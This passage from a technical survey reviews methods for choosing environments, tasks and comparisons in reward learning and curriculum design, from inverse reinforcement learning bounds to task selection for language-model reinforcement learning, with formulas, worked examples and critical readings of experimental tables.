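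Amin and Singh had earlier found a version that needs no task rewards and changes only where actions lead. The learner first finds the best and worst states by offering direct choices between pairs. Then, in every other state, it offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state, and adjusts the odds by binary search. For $d$ states, this takes on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ environments. Amin and Singh acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume a learner can change environments this freely.

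If the learner can set task rewards but not change the environment, Amin and colleagues' bound on the number of tasks rises to order $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is now the number of reward weights. Even that many tasks won't be enough if all the behaviours possible in that environment score the same on some combination of features, because no task reward can then reveal how much the person values that combination.

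If the learner must pick from a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh suggest a greedy rule that picks the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of rewards. With at most $n\ln(V/\varepsilon)$ environments, where $V$ is the starting volume, this rule comes within $\varepsilon$ of the volume that the best strategy can guarantee to rule out with $n$ environments. They tested several ways of choosing mazes on a 10-by-10 grid whose rewards ranged from 0 to 10. The best result from any single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

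### When the tasks arrive from outside

A household robot can't choose what its owner asks for. Amin and colleagues therefore also study a learner that must take whatever tasks come, even if an adversary picks them. The learner proposes a behaviour for each task. A proposal that falls short of the best behaviour by more than $\varepsilon$ counts as a mistake, and the person then demonstrates what they wanted.

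The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true reward and acts as if the reward at its centre were the true one. When it makes a mistake, it learns that the person's behaviour beats its own under the true reward, although not under the reward at the centre. This rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half. Each mistake shrinks the volume by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$. The volume can't shrink for ever, because rewards very close to the true one always survive. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

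$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

which is of order $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$, however many tasks arrive. For ten reward weights and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about 1,570 mistakes. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If each demonstration is a single path instead of a complete plan, the bound becomes $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, leaving out logarithms.

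A learner can make few mistakes without knowing the person's reward. If the same task is repeated, the learner can copy the first demonstration and be right every time without finding out what else the person cares about. It can then still make mistakes on a new kind of task.

### Looking for environments where the current estimate would fail

Practical methods choose among environments that a developer can actually build. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability distribution $\mathbb{P}$ over possible rewards and pick the environment

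$$T_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_T \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim \mathbb{P}}\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^\pi_{R,T}\big]$$

Here $V^*_{R,T}$ is the most any behaviour could earn in environment $T$ if $R$ were the true reward, and $V^\pi_{R,T}$ is what behaviour $\pi$ would earn. The difference between them is the *regret*. The minimum selects the behaviour with the lowest expected regret given what the learner believes about the reward, and the maximum selects the environment where this lowest expected regret is highest.

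Suppose the learner thinks the person's goal is equally likely to be the north door or the east door. In a maze where both doors are walled off, every behaviour earns nothing, so the regret is zero. If the doors are at opposite ends of a corridor, the learner has an even chance of heading the wrong way. The rule picks the corridor, where the person's choice will show which door is the goal. The rule ignores any uncertainty that would not affect behaviour in the available environments.

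In one experiment, a simulated expert walked through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. The learner could move obstacles but not the goals or the lava. After three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. It did not find all the goals from a single fixed maze, because the expert always walked to the nearest one. It also missed some goals when the mazes were random, and some random mazes blocked every goal.

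The team then ran a harder test with a continuous maze and three simulated robot bodies, varying walls, gravity and body features to create the environments. The learner saw a total of 50 demonstrations across five of 20 environments (ten in the maze). The table gives scores in ten new environments, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's level.

| Where the demonstrations came from | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
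|---|---|---|---|---|
| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |

Most of the gain came from using several environments rather than from choosing them. Averaged over the four columns, the score rose from 36.5 with one environment to 50.5 with several random ones and 56.8 with chosen ones. Choosing helped on the maze and Swimmer but not on the other two, and with only five or ten runs each, both gains are smaller than two standard errors. On Swimmer, copying the expert scored 130, far above any method that inferred a reward.

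He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, apply a similar idea to engineers who write reward functions by hand. An engineer adjusts the weights on features such as speed and distance from other cars until a simulated car drives well in a given scene. The car may still behave badly elsewhere. He and Dragan therefore treat the proposed weights $\tilde w$ as evidence about the true weights $w^*$:

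$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde w, M})\big)$$

where $\xi_{\tilde w,M}$ is the path the car takes in scene $M$ under the proposed weights, and $\beta$ reflects how careful the engineer is. Weights are a likely proposal if they produce good driving in that scene, whatever they would do in others. The method then shows the engineer the scene that it expects to reduce its uncertainty about $w^*$ the most.

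They tested this on a car that had to merge into the left lane, comparing their method with one baseline that picked scenes at random and another that picked the most crowded ones. With simulated engineers, the scenes their method chose led to better driving in new scenes than either baseline ($p < 0.05$). Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds with each method. The scenes their method chose again led, on average, to the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road.

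The useful scenes often did not look hard. In one, the current reward made the car crash on a nearly empty road with only two other cars. The crowded scenes tended to repeat difficulties the experts had already dealt with. Some chosen scenes exposed near misses that broke none of the seven rules for counting violations, so searching for violations would not have found them. But the method can only propose scenes from its development set, and He and Dragan warn that the car may still fail in unexpected ways if the real world differs drastically from that set.

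### An information rule with a guarantee

Neither of these methods has a guarantee on how many rounds it needs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) proves such a guarantee for a different rule. The learner has a finite set of environments that share the same states, actions and reward but differ in where the person starts and where actions lead. In each of $n$ rounds, it picks an environment and watches $m$ demonstrations. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the person chooses better actions more often, with a known degree of randomness. The goal is a small worst-case loss over all the environments in the set.

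How much environment $P$ can reveal depends on the matrix

$$\mathcal{H}_P(\theta) = \nabla^2_\theta V^*_P(\theta)$$

where $V^*_P$ is the best achievable value in $P$, including a bonus for randomness. The matrix measures how sensitive the person's behaviour in $P$ is to each combination of reward weights, and it plays the same part as Fisher information does for comparisons. If changing the weights in some direction would not change what the person does, the matrix is zero in that direction, and demonstrations in $P$ reveal nothing about it. Adding up the matrices of the environments used so far gives $\mathcal{H}_k$, the information after $k$ rounds. The *information gain* of an environment is then

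$$g_k(P) = \big\lVert \mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\, \mathcal{H}_P\, \mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2} \big\rVert_2$$

and the learner picks the environment where it is largest.

Suppose a robot is learning two reward weights, one for mud and one for stairs, and has collected 10 units of information about mud and 1 about stairs. A muddy field would add 4 units about mud, for a gain of $4/10 = 0.4$. A building with a few steps would add 1 unit about stairs, for a gain of $1/1 = 1$. The robot picks the building, although it provides less information in total. After two visits, the building's gain has dropped to $1/3$, which is below 0.4, so the robot picks the field next.

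Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in environment $P$ is at most about the gain $g_k(P)$ times a factor that is the same for every environment. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the environment with the largest gain. The rule resembles a G-optimal design in which the learner chooses whole environments instead of single comparisons. In their experiments, they used a variant based on the determinant, which is closer to a D-optimal design.

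The matrices depend on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know. The algorithm therefore begins with a *warm-up* that cycles through the environments until it has enough information in every direction they can reveal. The theory guarantees that the estimated gains are close to the true ones only after this warm-up. The learner fits its final reward to all the demonstrations, including those from the warm-up, whereas Chen and Wang's algorithm discards its pilot data.

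After the warm-up, the worst-case loss over the set is at most about

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $d_U$ is the number of reward dimensions that the environments can jointly reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The result assumes that the warm-up takes at most half the rounds and that $m$ is not too large. Twice as many rounds therefore halve the bound, whereas Das and colleagues' bound for prompts needs four times as many labels to halve. The difference arises because this person's behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. A small error in the weights then causes a loss proportional to the square of the error.

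The number of environments does not appear in the bound. Adding a thousand near-copies of one environment would lengthen the warm-up but not slow the learning after it. Cycling through all the environments, which is uniform sampling with environments as tasks, would keep using demonstrations on the copies. When a single environment is informative, the analysis guarantees only $d_\star|\mathcal{P}|/(nm)$ for this approach, where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of environments. Choosing by information therefore has the better guarantee only if there are more environments than dimensions to learn.

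In an environment outside the set, a second term appears that does not shrink with $n$. It measures how much behaviour there depends on directions that no available environment reveals. If none of the training sites has stairs, no number of demonstrations will show how the person feels about stairs. The remedy is to add a task that measures what is missing. A further error remains if the person acts on a slightly wrong idea of their own reward. The learned behaviour is then about as good as the person's, but more demonstrations won't improve it.

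### Up to five times fewer demonstrations

Villin and colleagues first tested the rule on random environments with 20 states, five actions and 100 reward weights. Each run had ten environments and 100 demonstrations. When all ten environments revealed the same things about the reward, the learner's method of choosing among them made no difference. The table covers two kinds of varied set. In the first, all pairs of environments differed to about the same degree. In the second, some environments had far more in common with the rest than others did. The figures are worst-case losses over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100.

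| How the learner chose environments | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Expected regret (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the evenly varied set, using all the environments in turn removed most of the loss, and choosing the most informative ones hardly improved on that. In the unevenly varied set, choosing reduced the loss by another 36%. The researchers created this unevenness deliberately, using a search that favoured large differences in how much each environment had in common with the others. The result therefore shows how much selection can help when the environments suit it, but not how often real environments will. The gain is also larger than the theory would suggest,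 since the bounds show an advantage for selection only when there are more environments than dimensions to learn, and here there were ten environments for 100 weights.

The largest reduction in demonstrations came from a set of 100 mazes on a 7-by-7 grid. Choosing mazes by information from the start took 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling through them reached with 100, one per maze. The figure of "up to five times fewer" comes from this result. Selection also did better than cycling with sets of five and 20 mazes.

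The rule often picked mazes in which no goal was reachable. The regret rule avoids these mazes because nobody can do badly in them. They are informative here because the simulated person wanders evenly when nothing is worth heading for, which shows that no square within reach is better than any other. A real person might give up instead, so the advantage of these mazes depends on the randomness assumed in the simulation.

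The warm-up hurt performance in the experiments. On the unevenly varied sets, spending a third of the budget on it raised the loss by about 15%, and spending the whole budget on it roughly tripled the loss. In the mazes, the version with a warm-up caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. Yet the theory requires a far longer warm-up, because the amount of information needed grows with the fourth power of the length of a demonstration. At the paper's settings, with demonstrations of 100 steps, meeting the condition takes more than ten million rounds. The experiments had 100, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Villin and colleagues suggest that the rule works without a warm-up because it may naturally begin with environments that cover new directions.

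A developer who can't wait for each demonstration before choosing the next environment could choose all the environments in advance. Villin and colleagues tried this by calculating the gains as if every reward weight were zero. This method did almost as well as the adaptive version on the random environments, but on the mazes it did worse than taking each environment in turn.

All these results come from small environments that the researchers could solve exactly, with linear rewards and simulated people. The method also needs an optimal policy for every environment, which takes a lot of computation for large sets. For larger problems, Villin and colleagues suggest using the last hidden layer of a neural network as the features, but they have not tested this.

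### Choosing environments for comparisons

A demonstration shows only what the person thinks is best, but a rater can also compare two poor options. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) use such comparisons by asking a designer to choose among a few candidate reward functions in one fixed training environment. In their example, a shopping agent buys a nonstop daytime flight for \$7, so its designer doesn't notice that the reward lacks a penalty for overnight flights. Choosing between a reward that would make the agent buy a \$6 overnight flight and one that would make it buy an \$8 daytime flight reveals the missing penalty. With simulated designers, carefully chosen questions led to smaller losses in new environments than random questions did.

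This is a form of pair selection, and it works only because the training environment contains an overnight flight. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the ambiguity about the reward that remains after comparing trajectories. When that ambiguity remains because the environment lacks the relevant situations, choosing better pairs won't remove it, but a new environment can.

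*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses the environment and the pair of paths to compare together. For each candidate environment, it draws several sets of reward weights from its current belief about the person's reward and plans the best path under each. It then picks the two paths whose comparison should reveal the most about the true weights. An outer search adjusts the environment, for example by moving objects on a table or changing the surface of a road, to make this comparison as informative as possible.

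One simulation isolates the effect of choosing the environment by replacing the chosen environments with random ones while keeping the same method for building pairs. The full method learned more accurate rewards than this version in all three settings: a lunar lander, a robot arm carrying coffee across a table, and a delivery robot. Only one baseline did about as well as the full method, and only on the delivery task. It combined random environments with random paths, which were more varied because they didn't have to reach the destination, but people later found these paths harder to judge.

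Tung and colleagues also tested the method with 25 people, who answered six comparisons per task. Participants were told what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the researchers had a true reward to check against. On the table task, the median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.97, compared with 0.75 for random environments and paths, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the delivery task, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57, a significant difference. Because the baseline's paths were random too, the study doesn't show how much the environments contributed. Participants rated the chosen comparisons easier to judge than the random ones, with a median of 6 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale. The drawback is computing time, because the method must plan a path for every sampled reward in every environment it considers. An earlier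 version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), notes that this can be slow when each path requires training a new policy.

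## Methods from multi-task active learning and curriculum design

A developer choosing tasks for raters can borrow from two older fields. In *multi-task active learning*, labels are expensive, so the learner chooses which tasks or examples should get them, aiming for low error on all the tasks with as few labels as possible. In *curriculum design*, a program usually checks each attempt, so feedback takes little more than computing time. The learner chooses which tasks to practise and in what order, aiming for a better policy after a given amount of training.

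Curriculum methods start from a definition of success, which preference labels are supposed to provide. For example, a unit test already defines a correct program, and the agent only has to learn to write one. Raters are needed because nobody has written down what a good answer is. All the methods in this section use class labels, reference answers, demonstrations or automatic rewards instead of preference labels. They are a source of ideas for preference learning, but their results are not evidence that those ideas work on it.

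### Choosing tasks before collecting any labels

In *Multi-Task Learning with Labeled and Unlabeled Tasks*, Pentina and Lampert (2017) start with many tasks that have only unlabelled examples. One example is market research on product reviews. Each product needs its own classifier because buyers care about different things in different products, and new products appear too fast to label them all. They also point out that each new task has a fixed cost for recruiting and training annotators. The same is true with specialist raters, and this favours labelling a few tasks heavily.

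Their algorithm picks the tasks from the unlabelled examples alone:

1. Measure how much the inputs of each pair of tasks differ. In practice, this means training a linear classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. If it does badly, the tasks are similar.
2. Choose the set $I$ of tasks to label, and decide how much each task $t$ should borrow from each labelled task $i$. This share is $\alpha_i^t$.
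3. Collect labels on the chosen tasks.
4. Train a separate classifier for every task, labelled or not, on its own weighted mix of the labels.

Step 2 minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i^t\,\mathrm{disc}(S_t,S_i) \;+\; \frac{A}{T}\lVert\alpha\rVert_{2,1} \;+\; \frac{B}{T}\lVert\alpha\rVert_{1,2}$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\mathrm{disc}(S_t,S_i)$ is the difference between the inputs of tasks $t$ and $i$. The first term is the average distance between a task and the labelled tasks it borrows from. The term with $A$ encourages each task to borrow from several labelled tasks. The term with $B$ stops any one labelled task from influencing too many others, because an error there would spread to all of them.

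If we drop the terms with $A$ and $B$, each task uses labels only from the nearest labelled task, and choosing the tasks becomes a clustering problem. Suppose task Q is 0.1 away from P and from R, P and R are 0.2 apart, and S is 0.6 away from all three. With a budget of two tasks, the algorithm chooses Q because it is a good substitute for P and R, and S because no other task can substitute for it. The average distance from a task to the nearest labelled one is then 0.05, compared with 0.175 if P and R were labelled.

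Pentina and Lampert tested this on reviews of 957 Amazon products, where each task was to tell positive reviews of a product from negative ones. The class labels came from star ratings, with 400 labels for each chosen product. The algorithm needed substantially fewer labelled products than random selection to reach the same accuracy. With about half the products labelled, the classifiers did almost as well as those trained with labels on every product.

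Part of the benefit came from concentrating the labels, whichever products received them. For example, giving 400 labels to each of 10% of the products takes the same budget as giving 40 to every product. Spreading the labels over all the products led to lower accuracy than concentrating them, even on products chosen at random.

The method assumes that tasks with similar inputs also have similar correct answers. Unlabelled data cannot confirm this assumption, and it can be completely wrong for preferences. Suppose raters judge the same responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The inputs are identical, so the distance between the two tasks is zero, and the algorithm would treat them as one task however often the verdicts conflict. The method is better suited to domains with different prompts, as long as people want similar things from similar requests. By contrast, the assumptions behind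 dividing labels by relevance hold better for criteria such as helpfulness than for domains.

### Labelling the task that the shared model fits worst

Ruvolo and Eaton (2013), in *Active Task Selection for Lifelong Machine Learning*, study a learner that takes on tasks in sequence and builds a representation that later tasks can reuse. They write each task's weights as $\theta_t = L s_t$, where $L$ is the shared representation and $s_t$ is a short list of coefficients specific to the task. Chen and Wang later used the same factorisation for preferences, with $B$ in place of $L$. The learner chooses its next task to make $L$ useful for tasks it has not seen yet.

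Their main rule, called *Diversity*, picks

$$t_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_t \; \min_s \; \Big( \lVert \hat\theta_t - L s \rVert^2_{D_t} + \mu \lVert s \rVert_1 \Big)$$

Here $\hat\theta_t$ is a model fitted to task $t$ alone from a small sample of labels, and $Ls$ is the closest match available in the shared representation. The matrix $D_t$ gives more weight to mismatches that would change the predictions, and the last term keeps $s$ sparse. A large value means that the task depends on something $L$ doesn't yet contain. The rule won't always pick the task with the highest error, because a task can be hard for every model and still fit the shared representation well. Corrado and colleagues' adaptive sampling likewise compares the general model with a specialist.

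The tests covered detecting land mines in 29 regions, recognising facial expressions (21 tasks), predicting exam scores at 139 London schools, and 100 synthetic tasks. The feedback was class labels or numerical scores. The table shows what percentage fewer tasks each rule needed than random selection, averaged over all performance levels.

| Rule | Land mines | Facial expressions | Synthetic | London schools |
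|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 29.4 | 14.6 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| Most information about $L$ | 5.1 | 0.5 | 10.2 | 29.8 |

The paper's figure of "up to 50% fewer tasks" is a best case, and typical savings with Diversity were 15–29%. When the learner had one known target task, a version of the information rule aimed at that target did best on three of the four datasets. Ruvolo and Eaton also tried starting with the task that the shared model already fitted best, as an easiest-first curriculum would. This approach did significantly worse than random selection in every case.

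These results look better when measured in tasks than in labels, because the learner needs some labels on every candidate task before it can choose. In the experiments, it received a quarter of each task's training labels for this purpose. Suppose there are 100 candidate tasks with 100 labels each, and random selection needs 40 tasks, or 4,000 labels. A learner that needs 29.4% fewer tasks uses 2,800 labels on 28 tasks, plus 25 labels on each of the other 72, for a total of 4,600. It would have to cut the number of tasks by 50% to use as few labels as random selection.

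The pilot also removes the saving in fixed costs, because a developer would have to recruit raters for every candidate task to find out which ones to skip. Pentina and Lampert's method avoids this by using no labels, but it needs a stronger assumption. When raters are inconsistent, a small pilot also produces a single-task model $\hat\theta_t$ that is mostly noise, which can make the shared representation seem to fit a task badly.

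### Tasks where the answer depends on the wording

Kung, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Active Instruction Tuning*, choose tasks for *instruction tuning*, which trains a language model on instructions paired with reference answers so that it can follow instructions it hasn't seen. They score a task by how much the model's predictions change when they alter its instruction. The model first answers $n$ examples under the original wording. The score, called *prompt uncertainty*, is

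$$U = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}\big|\,q_{ij}-p_i\,\big|$$

where $k$ is the number of altered instructions, $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to its own answer to example $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is the probability it gives to that same answer under the $j$-th altered instruction. If an answer has a probability of 0.6 originally and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 under three alterations, its score is 0.27. The experiments used 20 alterations, each made by dropping about a fifth of the words at random. This needs no labels, so a developer could score a task before paying anyone to work on it.

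The main test used a collection of English-language tasks and a model with 770 million parameters. Training began with 68 random tasks and added 68 more in each round. The table shows average scores on 119 unseen tasks, measured by how much the model's answers overlapped with reference answers.

| Training tasks | Chosen at random | Chosen by prompt uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 136 | 45.1 | 45.8 |
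| 204 | 46.1 | 46.7 |
| 272 | 47.0 | 47.9 |
| 340 | 47.6 | 48.4 |

Training on all 680 available tasks gave 49.1. The chosen 272 tasks did slightly better than 340 random ones, with about a fifth fewer tasks. The gains are small, though, and about the same size as the variation between runs.

In a second test, crowd workers compared how two versions of LLaMA-7B answered 252 instructions. At each training size from 1,000 to 8,000 tasks, the version trained on chosen tasks won 8 to 13 more comparisons than it lost. Kung and colleagues used human preferences to evaluate the models but trained both on reference answers, and they did not test RLHF.

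They also separated tasks that were sensitive to the wording of the instruction from tasks that were merely difficult, where the model gave its answer a low probability however they worded the instruction. Training on the sensitive tasks worked better than training on randomly selected tasks. Adding more of the difficult tasks brought no benefit, perhaps because they were too specialised to help with other tasks.

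Another experiment suggests that the score reflects what a model has yet to learn. After training on four word-analogy tasks, the model's prompt uncertainty on four other analogy tasks fell by 0.039 on average, compared with 0.0018 on 620 unrelated tasks. The drop in the score therefore revealed transfer without labels on the tasks that benefited.

For preference labelling, a model can follow a request perfectly and still fail to predict what people want from it. It may write a eulogy however the request is worded, but be unable to predict how much humour the mourners would welcome. A closer equivalent would be to alter a prompt and measure how much a reward model's predicted preference between two fixed responses changes. That would at least test the right model, but a reward model can also be consistently wrong about humour. Short prompts are a further problem, because dropping one word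 from a prompt such as "Do not mention the price" can reverse its meaning. The instructions in these experiments averaged 56 words, so most kept their meaning after losing a few.

### Demonstrations where earlier data are thin

A household robot may arrive with some training and then need demonstrations of the jobs it does badly. Bagatella, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *Active Fine-Tuning of Multi-Task Policies*, choose which job a person should demonstrate next. Their method, AMF, picks the task whose demonstration should reveal the most about the expert's behaviour across all the tasks the robot will face:

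$$c_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{c'} \; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \mathcal{I}\big(\pi(s_t,c)\,;\,\tau(c') \mid \text{data so far}\big)$$

$\mathcal{I}$ is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the expert's action $\pi$ in state $s_t$ of task $c$, after a demonstration $\tau(c')$ of task $c'$. The average is over the tasks $c$ the robot will have to do and the states the expert would visit in them. The value of a demonstration of opening one cabinet therefore includes how much it reduces uncertainty about opening another. Unlike the methods that choose environments to recover a reward, AMF learns the expert's actions without inferring the reward behind them.

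The benefit of AMF depended on how evenly the earlier training had covered the tasks. In a simple simulation, an agent had to move to points in 12 directions and began with 12 demonstrations. When it had one demonstration per direction, AMF improved only slightly faster than uniform sampling. AMF's advantage was larger when the 12 demonstrations covered just six directions, because uniform sampling then took about half of the new demonstrations from directions the agent already knew.

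The same pattern appeared with neural networks in two simulated robot environments, one with four tasks and one with five. AMF did better than uniform sampling when the earlier demonstrations covered only half the tasks, and about equally well when they covered all of them. Scripts or trained agents supplied the demonstrations in most of these experiments, but a further benchmark of four manipulation tasks used human demonstrations and gave similar results.

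Many developers of preference models have thousands of old labels on popular requests and few on anything else. By analogy, task selection should help them more than it helps someone starting with balanced data. But counting the existing labels might reveal most of the gaps, and Bagatella and colleagues did not compare AMF with a rule that gives new demonstrations to the tasks with the fewest old ones.

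They also met two practical problems that could affect reward models. One is measuring uncertainty in a large network. AMF worked best when it described each example by its effect on the network's gradients. It did worse with dropout and with features from the last layer, which preference methods with a linear reward head use. The other problem is forgetting, since a network can lose skills on the remaining tasks when training concentrates on the chosen ones. To limit this, they kept a copy of the original policy and blended its actions with those of the new one, relying more on the original wherever training had not clearly improved on it.

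### When tasks pull the model in different directions

Training on one task can make a model worse at another. Researchers detect this by comparing gradients, the directions in which each task's loss would push the parameters. Two tasks are in *conflict* if their gradients point in opposite directions. Conflict slows training, so it seems natural to avoid labelling examples that cause it.

*Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (Jung, Kang and Han, October 2026) found that it is a mistake to penalise conflict between tasks when choosing examples. Its method chooses images, and annotators then label each one for every task, such as classifying the image, locating objects and outlining them. The study is therefore about choosing examples rather than tasks, and its feedback is image annotations. With the same optimiser, a selection score that penalised conflict improved on random selection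 by an average of 5.9%, while a score that ignored conflict improved on it by 7.6%. Images that cause conflict seem to contain something the model has not yet learned to represent.

The evidence for seeking out conflict is weaker. Two versions in the paper that "embrace" conflict had gains of 9.3% and 10.5%, but both also switch to an optimiser that reduces interference between tasks during training. With the ordinary optimiser, the full method's gain was 8.2%, only slightly above the version that ignored conflict. The full method's score doesn't include conflict. The method first keeps the images that seem informative, then spreads its choices across different kinds of image.

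The case against penalising conflict fits Vu and colleagues' finding that pairs on which preference criteria disagree are worth keeping.

Jung and colleagues also prefer images on which the model's uncertainty about different tasks has different causes. Annotating such an image for several tasks can resolve several uncertainties, whereas if one blurred object makes the model unsure about every task, the annotations all resolve the same one. Adding this to the selection score raised the gain from 9.4% to 10.5%. This method might be useful when a rater can judge one pair of responses by several criteria in a single reading, because the extra judgments would be less likely to repeat one another.

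### Difficulty, learning progress and regret

Curriculum methods usually choose practice tasks by one of three measures. *Difficulty* compares the agent's current success rate with some ideal, often 50%. *Learning progress* is how much the agent's performance has changed recently. Many methods use the absolute value of the change, so that a task the agent is forgetting also gets more practice. *Regret* is how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. The table applies these measures to three invented tasks, with difficulty measured as $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a success rate of $p$.

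| Task | Success last week | Success now | Best possible | Difficulty score | Learning progress | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Solve a short puzzle | 10% | 30% | 90% | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Solve a long puzzle | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Ranking tasks by difficulty favours the coin toss, where practice is useless. Ranking them by learning progress favours the short puzzle, but the long one ranks low until the agent happens to improve at it. Ranking them by regret favours the long puzzle, even though the agent may not be ready for it. Calculating regret also requires an estimate of the best possible performance, which developers rarely know.

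Learning progress can guide task selection only once there is a history to measure it from, so *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) samples tasks uniformly for the first 16 rounds in all its adaptive curricula. After that, its learning-progress baseline samples each task with probability proportional to its score, or uniformly if every score is zero.

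An early test shows that the range of useful budgets can be narrow. In *A Model-based Approach for Sample-efficient Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Landolfi, Thomas and Ma (2019) trained a simulated four-legged robot to move at different velocities. The tasks shared the same physics, so the learner could reuse its model of them for new velocities. For each task, it trained a policy inside the model and compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the policy earned in the simulator. A large gap meant that errors in the model were reducing the policy's reward, so the gap served as a rough substitute for regret. The active version skipped tasks whose gap was small compared with those of earlier tasks.

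Active choice helped little with five tasks and a modest amount with 20. With 30 tasks it no longer helped, because the learner already did so well with randomly chosen tasks. Landolfi and colleagues concluded that their tasks were too easy to show large gains. They ran this test on only one family of tasks, with simulator reward as the feedback, but the reason for the pattern also applies to labelling. With very few tasks the learner has little basis for choosing, and once random tasks have covered everything it needs, active choice adds nothing.

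### Task-level curricula for language models

Since 2025, several teams have applied these ideas to reinforcement learning of language models, mostly on problems that a program can check. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the training problems into categories, such as levels of difficulty. Its method, SEC, treats the choice of category as a *multi-armed bandit*, the standard problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards.

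The payoff comes from the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse an attempt scored than the model's other attempts at the same problem. Suppose an attempt scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the model succeeds with probability $p$. The training algorithm subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, so a correct attempt has an advantage of $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and a wrong one has $-p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average size of the advantage, ignoring the sign, is then

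$$p\cdot\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The average absolute advantage is 1 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.6 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. Larger advantages cause larger updates, so SEC uses this average as a proxy for how much the model learns. After each training step, SEC updates a running average for each category and samples more from the categories where it is high. In practice, SEC began with easier problems and moved to harder ones as the model improved.

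The table compares the percentage of correct answers under SEC and under random problem selection, for two sizes of Qwen2.5. The three puzzle tests used a higher difficulty level than any in training.

| Test | 3B, random | 3B, SEC | 7B, random | 7B, SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 47.9 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 55.5 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 28.5 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 35.5 |
| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 31.3 | 38.1 | 43.6 | 41.8 |
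| MATH500 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| AMC22-23 | 34.5 | 35.1 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| AIME24 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 17.5 |

The average gain, including three tests at the training levels, was 2.9 percentage points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger one. The larger model did worse with SEC on three of the nine tests. The paper's largest relative improvement, 33% on AIME24, is the smaller model's rise from 7.5% to 10%. AIME has 30 problems, so this rise is less than one extra correct answer.

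The random baseline in these experiments samples levels uniformly on the puzzles, which had 10,000 training problems at each level. On mathematics, it samples each level in proportion to its number of problems, because the levels differ in size. Chen and colleagues also tried presenting problems from easiest to hardest, which can work much worse than random sampling. On Countdown, the smaller model's accuracy at the training levels was 55.1% with this order, compared with 85.9% with random sampling.

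Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DUMP*, use the same measure of advantage to choose among whole datasets, but add a bonus for those the model has rarely seen. Dataset $j$ has the score

$$\hat L_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(n_{\text{total}}+1)}{n_j+1}}$$

where $\hat L_j$ is the average size of recent advantages, $n_j$ is the number of samples drawn from the dataset so far, and $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number drawn from all of them. After 10,000 samples, a dataset that supplied 100 of them has a bonus of 0.43, and one that supplied 1,000 has a bonus of 0.14. If their advantages are equal, the default settings make the rarer dataset about 18 times as likely to supply the next sample. On logic puzzles with automatic rewards, DUMP learned faster than uniform sampling and reached a better final performance.

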